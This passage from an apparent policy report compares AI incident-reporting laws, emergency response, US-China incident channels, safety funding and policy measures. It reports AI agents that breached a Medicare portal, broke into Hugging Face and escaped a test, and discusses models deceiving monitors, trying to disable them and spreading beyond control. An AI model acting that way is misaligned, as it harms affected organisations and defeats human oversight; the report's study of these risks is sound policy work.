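- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

The deadline runs from when the company learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion about the cause is enough to require a report.

| | California | New York | EU |
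|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation that brings a model under the rules | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | Usually more than 10^25 operations |
| Main deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe an incident occurred | 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
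| Who receives the main report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The American fines are small for the companies involved. Both states can fine only developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so California's largest fine for one violation is less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue. Smaller developers of the most advanced models must also report, but face no fine under these laws if they don't.

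Both states keep the reports confidential, although officials may share them with other parts of government. California will publish anonymised summaries each year from 2027 and New York from 2028. Confidentiality may make companies more willing to admit mistakes, but a hospital could wait a year to learn about a fault that affects its systems, unless officials warn it separately.

Britain has no comparable duty for AI developers. The experts who drafted the EU code noted that AISI has no regulation to enforce. Older cybersecurity rules put reporting duties on the victims of incidents. British operators of essential services generally have 72 hours to report a serious incident, and important organisations in the EU must give an early warning within 24 hours. A 2022 American law directs CISA to set a 72-hour rule for critical infrastructure. But a victim such as a hospital can meet these deadlines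 without learning that an AI caused the incident.

### Whether these rules would have helped in Australia

The Medicare breach would probably not have met the definition of a reportable incident under the California and New York rules, unless the agent had also deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a higher catastrophic risk. A 72-hour reporting deadline would therefore probably not have applied.

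The European rules would have required faster notification if the portal had been in the EU. Even if OpenAI learned of the breach on the last day of August, it took ten days to tell the Australian government, twice the code's limit for a serious cybersecurity breach. But the deadline would not have shortened the one to three months before OpenAI learned of the breach. To reduce that delay, companies would have to monitor their agents better, and victims would need a way to find out whose agent had visited them.

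Australia also needed the information, and a report to officials in Brussels or California would help Australia only if those officials passed it on. In September 2026, 22 political leaders from 20 countries and the EU called on governments to report serious AI incidents to one another. The signatories included leaders from Australia, Germany, Canada and Kenya, according to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*.

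The Athens Roundtable brought together 140 officials and experts in London in December 2025. The Future Society's *Facing the Stakes of AI Together* (2026) says they discussed common reporting forms, secure ways to share information, and early warnings that reach the right regulators. With a common form, a company could send one report to several governments at once instead of working out each country's definitions during an emergency.

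### Deciding who leads

Once officials know about an incident, they have to decide who is in charge. Under a 2016 US directive, the FBI leads the investigation of a major cyberattack and the Department of Homeland Security, mainly through CISA, helps the victims. Health officials lead the response to an outbreak. In Britain, a different department leads the response to each kind of emergency, and ministers coordinate the largest responses through a committee, COBR. EU member states run their own emergency services, while EU bodies help them share information and send aid.

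Officials may have to respond to an AI incident for several days without knowing whether it is a crime, an accident or an attack by a foreign government. Suppose an AI agent shuts down hospitals in six American states. If criminals sent it, the FBI needs to preserve evidence. If it escaped from a company's test, the company's engineers may be the only people who know how to stop it. If a foreign government is using it, the armed forces may want to respond.

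RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) recommends that governments and companies agree in advance on what counts as loss of control, whom to warn and how to contain the system. Rehearsals would help them find out whether those arrangements work. A useful rehearsal for the hospital case would withhold the cause from participants and test whether they could still agree on who gives orders.

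President Trump announced an "AI Force" in September, and Gizmodo reported in October that he had chosen Jay Clayton to lead it. A single leader could settle disputes between agencies if he has authority over them and enough technical staff to advise him.

### Containing the system

A company can usually stop its own agents, as OpenAI did during the escape on 20 September. Governments may need to intervene if the company hasn't noticed the problem, disputes it or can't find every copy of an agent.

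The California and New York laws concern disclosure and don't let officials order a dangerous model switched off. The European Commission will have more direct powers from 2 August 2026, when it can request information, obtain access to a model and order its recall, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A recall takes a model off the European market, so it may do little to stop an agent already running on a company's own computers in California. British ministers can make temporary regulations in a serious emergency and might be able to use them to close a data centre, but nobody has tested this for AI.

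Containment can also do harm, because hospitals and businesses may depend on the same model. Suppose a faulty agent does $20 million of damage an hour, and switching off the model suspected of running it would cost other users $5 million an hour. If switching off the right model would stop all the damage, officials should order the shutdown once they think there is more than a 25% chance that the suspected model is responsible. If they wait a day for proof and the suspicion turns out to be right, the delay costs a net $360 million. Officials who agree on a threshold in advance are less likely to spend that day arguing about how much proof they need.

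Jackson compares AI incidents to fires, which can start small and spread or start large. A quick shutdown could stop a faulty agent before it moves from one hospital to the next, but it would do much less against a pathogen that someone had already designed with a model's help and released.

### Restoring services and investigating the cause

Restoring services requires less knowledge of AI. A hospital restores its records from a backup in much the same way whether a person or an AI agent deleted them. American federal agencies can send money and specialists to a disaster area, British councils and emergency services plan together for local emergencies, and EU members can request help from one another. The EU is also setting up a reserve of private cybersecurity firms that can assist after a large attack. This help could still run short if one AI flaw disabled hundreds of organisations at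 once, since they would all need the same specialists.

Hospitals that used AI before the incident would also have to decide when to turn it back on. They would need to know what had gone wrong, which requires a competent investigation.

The United States and Britain have independent bodies that investigate plane crashes, but neither has an equivalent for AI. The American Cyber Safety Review Board investigated major cyberattacks until the government dismissed its members in January 2025. The EU's code requires a company to analyse the root cause of an incident and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The company writes the report itself, although the AI Office can ask for more information. Outside investigators could examine the agents' records after the Hugging Face break-in because OpenAI gave them access.

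A standing investigation board with legal powers could interview staff, preserve records and publish lessons for every company. It would need strict security, since a detailed account of how an agent escaped could help someone repeat the attack. Casper and Mindermann say that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that companies need stronger incentives to use those methods. Investigations would therefore do more good if a regulator could require companies to fix the faults the board found.

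### A channel between Washington and Beijing

Some incidents could also cause a diplomatic crisis. For example, if an American company's AI agent accidentally disabled a Chinese power station, Chinese officials might think it was a deliberate attack. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reported that in September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and to hold regular talks about AI's risks and benefits. The White House calls the subject "super intelligence", but it uses that term for AI in general, so the channel could be used before superhuman systems exist.

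The governments still have to decide when to use it. The Tribune compares the plan with the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, when both sides knew what a nuclear incident looked like. There is no similar agreement on what an AI incident looks like. Experts interviewed by VOA suggested possible triggers, including an agent that breaks into the other country's websites and an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution said that both leaders should hear quickly about incidents affecting the control of nuclear weapons.

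Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. Currently, an American warning might begin with a company's report to California, due within 15 days. State officials would then have to decide to forward it to Washington before anyone there could warn Beijing. A hospital could be offline for weeks before its government learned that the cause was an accident.

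In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China were setting up the direct channel and expected to share good practice on testing models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Later that month, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that, according to Bessent, Trump and Xi Jinping had also agreed at their meeting in China that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement after the talks included this agreement, so officials on each side may later disagree about what the leaders meant.

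Even a modest channel could be useful. An engineer who can confirm that an attack came from a runaway agent, and explain how to block it, might prevent retaliation. But the other government would have to believe the explanation, and a country that had attacked deliberately could also use the channel to call it an accident. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need a habit of talking before a crisis. If officials had exchanged honest reports about small incidents, they would have more reason to trust a report about a large one.

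### What response capacity is worth if failure is total

On the continuum view, all six stages are worth funding, because governments will use them repeatedly and can improve them after each disaster. On the all-or-nothing view, the early stages could still help prevent total failure, but restoring services and investigating the cause would come too late.

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), RAND's Michael Vermeer examines what governments could try if an AI had already spread across the world's computers. He considers shutting down the internet, destroying electronics with nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, and using specialised AI to hunt the rogue system. None of these options is dependable. Nuclear explosions or a global internet shutdown would also do enormous damage, and the rogue AI might have prepared for both.

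Response capacity is more valuable before the point of no return than after it. Before an AI becomes uncontrollable, it or an earlier version might deceive its monitors or break out of a test. Participants at the Athens Roundtable described incidents as sensors that could show when AI was approaching limits governments had agreed it must not cross.

Such a warning helps only if every stage of the response works. Suppose, as an invented example, that the chance of total failure is 10% and that 40% of those failures would be preceded by a warning sign. Somebody must detect and report the sign in time, officials must then order a shutdown, and the shutdown must work and last. If each of these three steps has an 80% chance of success, the response would prevent about a fifth of the failures, reducing the risk from 10% to about 8%. If nobody had authority to order the shutdown, the risk would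 stay at 10% however good the reporting was.

The benefit would also disappear if the developer restarted the system before anyone had fixed the underlying problem, or if a rival made the same mistake. This is partly why MIRI wants an international off switch as well as emergency plans for individual companies.

People who fear total failure have reason to want different reporting rules, because an early sign of it might do no damage. California and New York define most types of critical incident by the damage they do, which suits a government preparing for mid-scale disasters. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines incidents more broadly, including events that could have caused harm but didn't. The EU code mentions such near misses only as supporting evidence in reports about more serious events. If companies had to report a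 model's first serious attempt to disable its monitors, even if the attempt failed, officials could investigate while they still had the power to stop the model.

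## How philanthropic and government money is divided

Governments, charities and companies have announced large sums for AI safety and AI resilience, but the announcements combine promised money with money already paid, and often put several kinds of work under one label. The published figures therefore give only a rough idea of how much goes towards preventing total failure and how much towards mid-scale disasters.

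### Promises, commitments and payments

A pledge is a public promise to give money, and it might not name recipients or dates. A commitment is an agreement to give a particular recipient a particular sum, often over several years. A payment is money that has reached the recipient.

The clearest figures come from Coefficient Giving, the charity formerly called Open Philanthropy. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the charity committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (bringing new people and organisations into the field) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. The charity expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. Its biosecurity commitments rose from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025 and had passed $150 million partway through 2026.

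Individual grants have grown too. The largest, $160 million, goes to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Coefficient's staff also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. If Coefficient counts both grants in 2026, they add about $138 million to that year's commitments, but the two organisations would spend only about $58 million of that in each of the first two years.

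Other charities have smaller programmes. The MacArthur Foundation, Omidyar Network and eight other American foundations launched Humanity AI in October 2025, pledging $500 million over five years. Its themes are democracy, education, culture, work and security, so it mostly deals with everyday harms from AI. Schmidt Sciences, the research charity of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, announced $10 million in early 2025 for the science of AI safety.

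The British government gave £100 million in 2023 to the taskforce that became AISI. The institute also runs the Alignment Project, which funds independent alignment research. A $7.5 million gift from OpenAI helped bring the project's funding to more than £27 million, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. In 2024 the US Congress allowed up to $10 million for the predecessor of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart. The EU has set aside €36 million over three years for its reserve of cybersecurity firms.

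The last column of the table is a judgement based on each programme's stated purpose.

| Programme | Amount and period | Status | Stated purpose | Main target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, AI | Over $1 billion, 2026 | Commitments, forecast for the full year | Technical safety, security, fieldbuilding | Several, mostly total failure |
| Coefficient Giving, biosecurity | Over $150 million, part of 2026 | Commitments | Reducing biological risks | Mid-scale disaster and total failure |
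| OpenAI Foundation, long term | $25 billion, no time frame | Pledge | Curing diseases; AI resilience | Several, and much of it isn't about AI harm |
| OpenAI Foundation, first year | At least $1 billion, year from March 2026 | Pledge | Life sciences, jobs, AI resilience, communities | Several, and much of it isn't about AI harm |
| OpenAI Foundation, AI resilience | Over $130 million, 2026 | Grants not yet final when announced | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety, young people | Several |
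| OpenAI's non-profit, all grants | $7.6 million, 2024 | Paid | Various | Several |
| Humanity AI | $500 million, five years from 2025 | Pledge | Democracy, education, culture, work, security | Everyday harm |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million, 2025 | Commitments | Science of AI safety | Several |
| AISI | £100 million, from 2023 | Government allocation | Testing and research | Several |
| Alignment Project | Over £27 million, total by February 2026 | Commitments from its funders | Independent alignment research | Mostly total failure |
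| CAISI's predecessor | Up to $10 million, 2024 | Limit set by Congress | Testing and standards | Several |
| EU cybersecurity reserve | €36 million, three years from 2025 | Government allocation | Help after large cyberattacks | Mid-scale disaster |

Adding up the rows would give a misleading total. The OpenAI Foundation's resilience grants count towards both its $1 billion and its $25 billion, and the figures cover periods of different lengths.

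### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation is the non-profit that controls OpenAI. When the company restructured in October 2025, the Foundation received a 26% stake, worth about $130 billion according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). That month the Foundation promised to spend $25 billion on curing diseases and on AI resilience, but WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) notes that it gave no time frame. In March 2026 the Foundation's chair, Bret Taylor, wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year, including early spending towards the $25 billion.

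These promises are far larger than the non-profit's past spending. Its expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, the year OpenAI set up its for-profit business. It gave away $7.6 million in 2024, of which about $2 million went to AI safety. The University of California, Berkeley, received $950,000 for alignment research, and another $1 million went to a safety fund at the Meridian Institute, which then managed the AI Safety Fund, a joint project of AI developers and charities. The AI Safety Fund had just over $10 million in total, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

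Even at $1 billion a year, the Foundation would need 25 years to spend $25 billion. For someone who expects superhuman AI within ten years, the speed of its grantmaking therefore matters more than the size of its pledge.

OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba runs the AI resilience programme. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, he wrote that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants in four areas:

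- Biosecurity, with priority for measures that work against any pathogen, such as protective equipment and cleaner indoor air.
- Cybersecurity, mainly for important organisations that can't afford strong defences themselves.
- Model safety, including independent testing and alignment research.
- The effects of AI on young people, starting with independent research.

Zaremba did not say how much each area would receive. The OpenAI Foundation's ten latest posts as of 5 November included no list of recipients. The published total is consistent with model safety receiving $10 million or $100 million.

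The Foundation's other announcements show roughly how resilience compares with its other priorities. It announced its first $100 million for life sciences in April. In September, Mahajan and Trefethen (2026), in *Public Data for Health*, described more than $125 million in grants for scientific datasets. Community organisations received $9.5 million in one round of 2026 grants and $50 million in another, which went to 163 non-profits according to OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026). These and the resilience grants total about $415 million, of which AI resilience is slightly under a third. The total excludes the Foundation's separate jobs programme, so the true share is probably lower.

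The OpenAI Foundation calls itself a separate non-profit that operates independently, but it controls OpenAI and owns a large part of it. At the October 2025 valuation, a 1% fall in OpenAI's value would cost the Foundation $1.3 billion, more than the minimum it pledged for its first year. It therefore has a financial reason not to support campaigns to halt AI development. Its grantees may also come to depend on the company. In a job advertisement, *Program Officer, AI Resources*, the Foundation seeks someone to manage a partnership with OpenAI for access to models and computing power, which it wants to share with grantees. A non-profit that tested OpenAI's models could then need OpenAI's cooperation to keep working.

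The same tie gives the Foundation an influence on safety that other charities lack. Its board's safety and security committee oversees safety practices across the company, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano has joined the committee. Stopping the release of one dangerous model might do more good than all of the Foundation's grants. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor, told WTOP News that whether OpenAI's product serves humanity is as important as whether its wealth goes to charity.

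OpenAI the company also makes pledges, which are easy to confuse with the Foundation's. In September 2026 it promised $1 billion of subsidised access to its cybersecurity tools, training and technical support. The Standard's *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefense effort amid AI safety scrutiny* reports that the first recipients will be American operators of essential services, such as water utilities, electricity grids and community banks. Because the help is in kind, it may cost OpenAI much less than $1 billion. A small utility will benefit only if its staff have time to use the tools. In November the company promised $2 million for research on AI and children, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* (2026).

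### Why nobody can divide the money cleanly

Many grants serve more than one purpose. Redwood Research studies AI control, which means ways to keep an AI from doing serious damage even if it is misaligned. These methods might prevent a takeover or stop an agent from breaking into a hospital's computers. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt also helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, a bounded failure. Both sides of the severity debate use Epoch AI's figures on how quickly AI is improving.

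The split between categories therefore depends on how one counts such grants. Coefficient Giving's 2026 figures are $1 billion for AI and $150 million for biosecurity. If all the AI money counts towards preventing total failure and all the biosecurity money towards preventing mid-scale disasters, 87% of the total goes to preventing total failure. If half of the AI money is for mid-scale disasters instead, that share falls to 43%. If all the AI money counts towards preventing total failure and the biosecurity money is meant to prevent a pandemic that kills everyone, the share rises to 100%.

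Funders also label similar work differently. The OpenAI Foundation counts model safety as part of resilience, while Coefficient Giving counts similar research as technical AI safety. Comparing "resilience" spending with "safety" spending would put the same alignment project in different categories depending on who funded it.

AI companies pay for a lot of safety research themselves, but most don't publish how much they spend. Even a published total would be hard to interpret, because training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell. Some charitable grants aren't public either. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a survey of funders, used Coefficient Giving's published grants and had no total for its unpublished ones.

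Governments spend large sums on protection against mid-scale disasters without calling any of it AI safety. CISA, for example, had a budget of roughly $3 billion in 2024, about three times what Coefficient Giving expected to commit to AI in 2026. Most of CISA's work would be necessary even if AI did not exist, but it would also help after an AI-assisted attack on a power company. Protection against mid-scale disasters looks much better funded if CISA's budget is counted.

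Some comparisons are still fairly reliable because they use one funder's own categories or involve very large differences. Coefficient Giving committed more than five times as much to AI as to biosecurity in both 2024 and 2025, and its 2026 figures suggest a similar ratio. The Alignment Project, the table's largest government-run fund devoted solely to alignment research, had raised about a tenth as much in total as Coefficient committed to AI in one month. The OpenAI Foundation's long-term pledge is more than 3,000 times what its predecessor paid out in 2024.

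### Whether fear of extinction takes money from nearer harms

Critics of the all-or-nothing view say that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does now. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested part of this claim with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its present harms, such as discrimination and misinformation, or its benefits. The researchers then asked participants how worried they were about various risks.

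People who read about catastrophe became more worried about it but no less worried about present harms. Participants were also more concerned about present harms than about extinction. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, concluded that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more cautious, saying in a University of Zurich statement that discussion of long-term risks doesn't automatically make people less alert to present problems.

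The experiments are good evidence against the claim that a few alarming headlines make the public forget nearer harms, but they are much weaker evidence about budgets. Participants could report more worry about extinction without worrying less about biased hiring software, whereas a ministry can't spend the same pound on both. Participants were also members of the public, while a few programme officers and officials decide where most of the money goes. Years of lobbying and news coverage might affect those people differently from a short experiment.

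An experiment could get closer by asking participants to divide a fixed sum between risks. Comparing what foundations and legislatures spent before and after a surge of attention to extinction would be better still, though other events would make it hard to identify the cause of any change.

Coefficient Giving's budget is weak evidence against crowding out. Its commitments to AI and to biosecurity each roughly doubled in 2025, and in 2026 it was significantly increasing its giving to global health and farm animal welfare. But none of these other areas concerns everyday harm from AI, and they might have grown faster if AI had received less.

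Overall, the charitable money in the table favours extreme risks over everyday harms. Humanity AI's pledge works out at $100 million a year, about a tenth of Coefficient's expected AI commitments for 2026. The donors are different, so this doesn't show that one cause took money from the other. Courts, labour ministries and data protection regulators also deal with everyday harms at public expense.

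Public opinion can still affect government budgets, but warnings about extinction may be a poor way to change it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that such warnings have not led to sustained public pressure. They think people avoid the subject of death, underestimate exponential growth and can't see how the warnings relate to their own lives. They report a test of campaign messages on 1,063 people and present it as support for focusing on nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. The writers work for campaigning and policy organisations, so they have a professional interest in the result.

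If they are right, people who fear total failure might do better to campaign on jobs. But that could lead to laws on jobs that do nothing to stop a superhuman AI. MIRI's blunter message avoids that problem but might win less support.

### How the spending compares with each view

Someone who accepts MIRI's argument would want to fund governments' ability to halt AI development first, but little of the money in these figures goes to that. Coefficient Giving's main AI total covers technical work, security and fieldbuilding. The large grants it describes pay for research and data, though it has also hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington. The money for alignment fits the all-or-nothing view better. Besides the $160 million for Resolution, Coefficient gave an initial $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that aims to draw top mathematicians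 into AI safety. When OpenAI funded the Alignment Project, it said that some research should still matter if today's main methods don't scale.

On the continuum view, the private money looks badly divided, since Coefficient gives biosecurity a small fraction of what it gives AI. The Four Pillars plan for respirators, clean buildings and early detection might cost up to $1 billion. At $150 million a year, Coefficient would need almost seven years to pay that full amount, even if it funded no other biosecurity work. Supporters of the continuum view can be more positive about OpenAI's cybersecurity pledge, which is meant for the kind of small utility that Kapoor and Narayanan think governments neglect. They would probably also expect governments, not charities, to pay for most resilience, because it protects everybody and requires spending every year.

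Coefficient says it looks for important problems that are also neglected, meaning that few people work on them or fund them. Extra money tends to do more good there, because the first funders in any field can choose the best projects. If increasing a field's budget by a given percentage always brings the same progress, an extra $1 million would achieve nearly seven times as much in a field with $150 million as in one with $1 billion. A funder should still choose the larger field if progress there is worth more than seven times as much, which someone who expects total failure could easily believe.

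This argument depends on which budgets a funder counts. Biosecurity looks neglected beside AI safety if only Coefficient's grants count, but public health agencies also fund work to stop outbreaks. Alignment would look less neglected if AI companies published their internal spending. A field can also be short of money because nobody has found a promising way to spend it. For example, few large funders pay for campaigns for an international halt. A supporter would call that a gap, while a sceptic would say the campaigns are unlikely to succeed.

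More money may also achieve less than the calculation suggests because there aren't enough people to use it. Coefficient says that staff time is the main limit on its growth, and that AI safety and biosecurity have more promising projects than people to work on them. It expects a wave of new donations and wants organisations to grow before the money arrives, since hiring and planning take time. It therefore thinks a dollar is more useful now than in two years.

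For a small donor, the best opportunities may be projects that large funders avoid. One fund in the *AI safety funder bulletin* makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000, while Coefficient's grant to Resolution is 800 times that maximum. An extra $200,000 would hardly affect Resolution's work, but it could pay for a researcher to investigate OpenAI for a year or more without relying on money from the company or its Foundation.

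## Measures that pay off under both views, and measures that help one and harm the other

Donors and officials who are unsure which view is right can start with measures that people on both sides want. In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor joined three of the people who wrote *AI 2027* to list some of these measures in Asterisk. The essay grew out of a two-day workshop where some of the five had looked for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none.

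### Policies that both sides support

Both sides say that nobody has solved alignment and that tests will often miss misaligned behaviour. They want more alignment research and want people to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. Narayanan and Kapoor see alignment as one useful protection among several. *AI 2027* agrees about weaker systems but expects the other protections to fail as AI becomes superhuman, so safety would then depend on alignment.

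Neither side would let current AI systems run data centres, nuclear weapons, technology companies or government decision-making on their own. *AI 2027* might allow some of this later, once somebody has rigorously shown that a system is aligned or under control.

They also agree that developers should have to disclose their safety measures, and that independent auditors should test models during training as well as at the end. Whistleblowers and outside researchers should have legal protection. Governments should hire technical experts, partly to coordinate the defences that people outside the AI companies need to build.

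Both sides also want governments to watch for a secret intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself inside a company without outsiders knowing. Unlike *AI 2027*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect limits such as a shortage of real-world data to slow this improvement, but they accept that rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous. They say openness about AI development is useful even if such an explosion never happens.

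The agreement is mostly limited to the next few years, before AI can do virtually everything that top humans can, and none of the shared policies limits who may build or release a powerful model.

### Policies tested against several futures

Another way to find robust measures is to imagine several futures and keep the measures that do well in all of them. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, did this for Europe in *AI Preparedness*, using five scenarios:

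- Plateau: AI progress slows and open-weight models spread.
- Big AI: a few companies control the most capable systems.
- Arms Race: the United States and China compete, and safety comes second.
- Diplomacy: a serious incident, or strong evidence of danger, leads governments to cooperate.
- Takeoff: AI fully automates AI research.

CFG's evaluators started with more than 40 policy options. They judged how urgent, politically realistic and difficult each one was, and how well it would work in each scenario. Each evaluator also chose a top ten. CFG kept 20 options and rated six as very urgent:

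- unify the EU's capital markets, so AI companies can raise money more easily
- pay AI experts nearly as much as industry does to work in government
- create zones where companies can build data centres quickly
- use AI to defend critical infrastructure against cyberattacks
- fund research that makes AI models harder to misuse, especially open ones
- fund basic AI safety science.

Government expertise in AI is useful in every scenario. Officials would need it to judge dangers quickly in Arms Race and Takeoff, and to check whether other countries were keeping an agreement in Diplomacy. Even in Plateau, experts would help manage ordinary uses of AI. As a warning, CFG cites a report that the Dutch government commissioned from its own advisers. By CFG's account, the report took three and a half years, ran to 500 pages and came out three weeks before ChatGPT without mentioning large language models.

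CFG's ratings are judgements, mainly about how well Europe would do in each future rather than how many AI disasters a policy would prevent. Building data centres faster would give Europe more bargaining power, but MIRI would count it as a harm. None of the five scenarios is one where AI has already taken over, so a policy can do well in all of them and still do nothing to prevent total failure.

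RAND's *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) looks for agreement on broader aims. It argues that people will benefit from AI only if they keep meaningful control over their lives and rival powers remain stable enough to make that possible. Yuan (2026), introducing the report for Fudan University, stresses its claim that the United States and China both want to avoid futures in which they can no longer decide for themselves. This shared aim is a reason for them to cooperate, but it doesn't settle which measure either government should fund first.

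Another, more specific RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), recommends that the United States make itself more resilient whatever course AI takes, without trying to win the race or slow it down. This strategy suits the continuum view better than the all-or-nothing view.

### Nine measures compared

The table gives a rough judgement of nine measures, based on the arguments of both sides.

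| Measure | Benefit if the all-or-nothing view is right | Benefit if the continuum view is right | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting model files from theft | Keeps reckless groups from stealing a nearly superhuman AI | Keeps criminals from copying a model and removing its safeguards | Outside researchers find it harder to study the model |
| Incident reporting | May reveal early signs that an AI is escaping control | Helps others avoid the same accident | Detailed reports could help attackers |
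| Outside audits | Check a developer's safety claims before a dangerous training run | Find faults before they hurt anyone | A good result can create false confidence |
| Whistleblower protection | Helps expose secret self-improvement | Helps expose faults that a company is hiding | Employees might leak dangerous technical details |
| Hardening infrastructure | Small; may slow a moderately capable AI | Large; fewer and shorter breakdowns | High cost; AI-run defences give attackers a new target |
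| Monitoring computing power | Large; makes a halt enforceable | Small; shows who is building advanced models | Governments could abuse the power it gives them |
| Release restrictions | Small; do nothing about AI inside the company | Give defenders a few months to prepare | Some people who need the model for defence can't get it |
| Open weights | Small; more people can do safety research | More competition and wider study of flaws | Nobody can recall a dangerous model |
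| Halting development | Very large, if it lasts long enough | Delays new kinds of attack | Delays medical and economic benefits; could lead to conflict between countries |

The first four measures help under both views and do fairly little harm, though they work mostly by giving people information or time. Monitoring computing power is harder to classify. A government would have to monitor chips to enforce a halt, but it could also monitor them without ordering one. People who fear total failure therefore have a strong reason to want monitoring early, while Kapoor and Narayanan could see it as the first step towards the escalating restrictions they warn about.

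Measures that look robust separately can also conflict. CFG wants AI to defend critical infrastructure because attacks now happen too quickly for human defenders. The joint essay opposes giving AI autonomous control over critical systems. An AI that can disconnect part of a power grid in a second, without human approval, has some of that control. A grid operator could let the AI block suspicious traffic on its own but require a person to approve anything that cuts off electricity. This would slow the response to the worst attacks.

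### Spreading AI widely or keeping it in a few hands

The joint essay supports spreading AI products through the economy, partly because defenders can learn to use them against cyberattacks. But attackers can learn from the same products.

Companies can avoid part of this conflict by selling access to a model without releasing its weights, because they can still ban criminals or withdraw a faulty version. However, thousands of hospitals might then depend on one developer's model and share its flaws, which is the danger Narayanan and Kapoor see in concentration. CFG hopes that research on safer open models will reduce the pressure to restrict them. That depends on developing safeguards that users can't remove, since users can often remove the current ones.

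Concentrating development in one place may make total failure less likely, but it creates a single point of failure. Suppose, for illustration, that ten companies each have a 1% chance of building an AI that permanently escapes control. The chance of at least one escape is about 9.6%. If a government moved all the work into one closely guarded project with a 3% chance of such an escape, that risk would fall by more than two thirds. But suppose there is also an 8% chance that someone uses the project to seize power permanently. The overall chance of a permanent disaster is then about 10.8%, slightly higher than before. Centralizing development is therefore worthwhile only if others can restrain whoever runs the project.

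### When preventing an accident makes a ban less likely

Different routes to survival can also require different actions. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four ways humanity could survive the next few thousand years.

| How humanity survives | What people should do |
|---|---|
| Technical plateau: building extremely powerful AI proves too difficult | Work on less dramatic harms, such as accidents and misinformation |
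| Cultural plateau: humanity bans research towards such AI | Use accidents to build support for a ban |
| Alignment: powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity | Fund alignment research and treat AI systems as partners, so that they have less reason to compete with people |
| Oversight: people reliably detect and disable dangerous AI | Work hard to prevent accidents and monitor AI systems |

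Humanity needs only one of these four to work. If each has a 50% chance of working when the ones before it have failed, the chance that all four fail is 6.25%. If each has only a 10% chance, the chance that all four fail is about 66%.

Cappelen and colleagues point out that preventing accidents could make a ban less likely. In their example, an AI in 2030 can destroy a small city, but safety technology stops it. Because the city survives, AI development continues. Ten years later, a more powerful AI gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. They think some safety work should therefore aim to make accidents and near-accidents lead to a ban. This may also be a reason to hold companies liable after an accident instead of requiring a licence before release, since licences are more likely to prevent the accident. They don't conclude that anyone should let a particular accident happen.

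Invented numbers show why the argument is uncomfortable. Suppose preventing an accident saves 50,000 lives but makes a ban 0.1 percentage points less likely, and a ban would reduce the chance of extinction by 10 points. Preventing the accident then causes 800,000 expected deaths, 16 times as many as it prevents. But nobody knows whether a disaster would make a ban more or less likely, let alone by how much. In the Sable story, a pandemic leads people to give AI more power. A government frightened by a foreign cyberattack might also race to build stronger AI of its own. The loss of 50,000 lives is certain, so it is a much better guide to action than a guess about politics.

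Campaigners can also use near-accidents. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody and did little economic damage, but it helped persuade the head of a leading AI company to call for slower development.

### The proposals to slow development

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies issued a statement with 1,386 signatories. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI research. The signatories wanted the option of slowing down, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. One of them warned that a badly designed version could make things worse.

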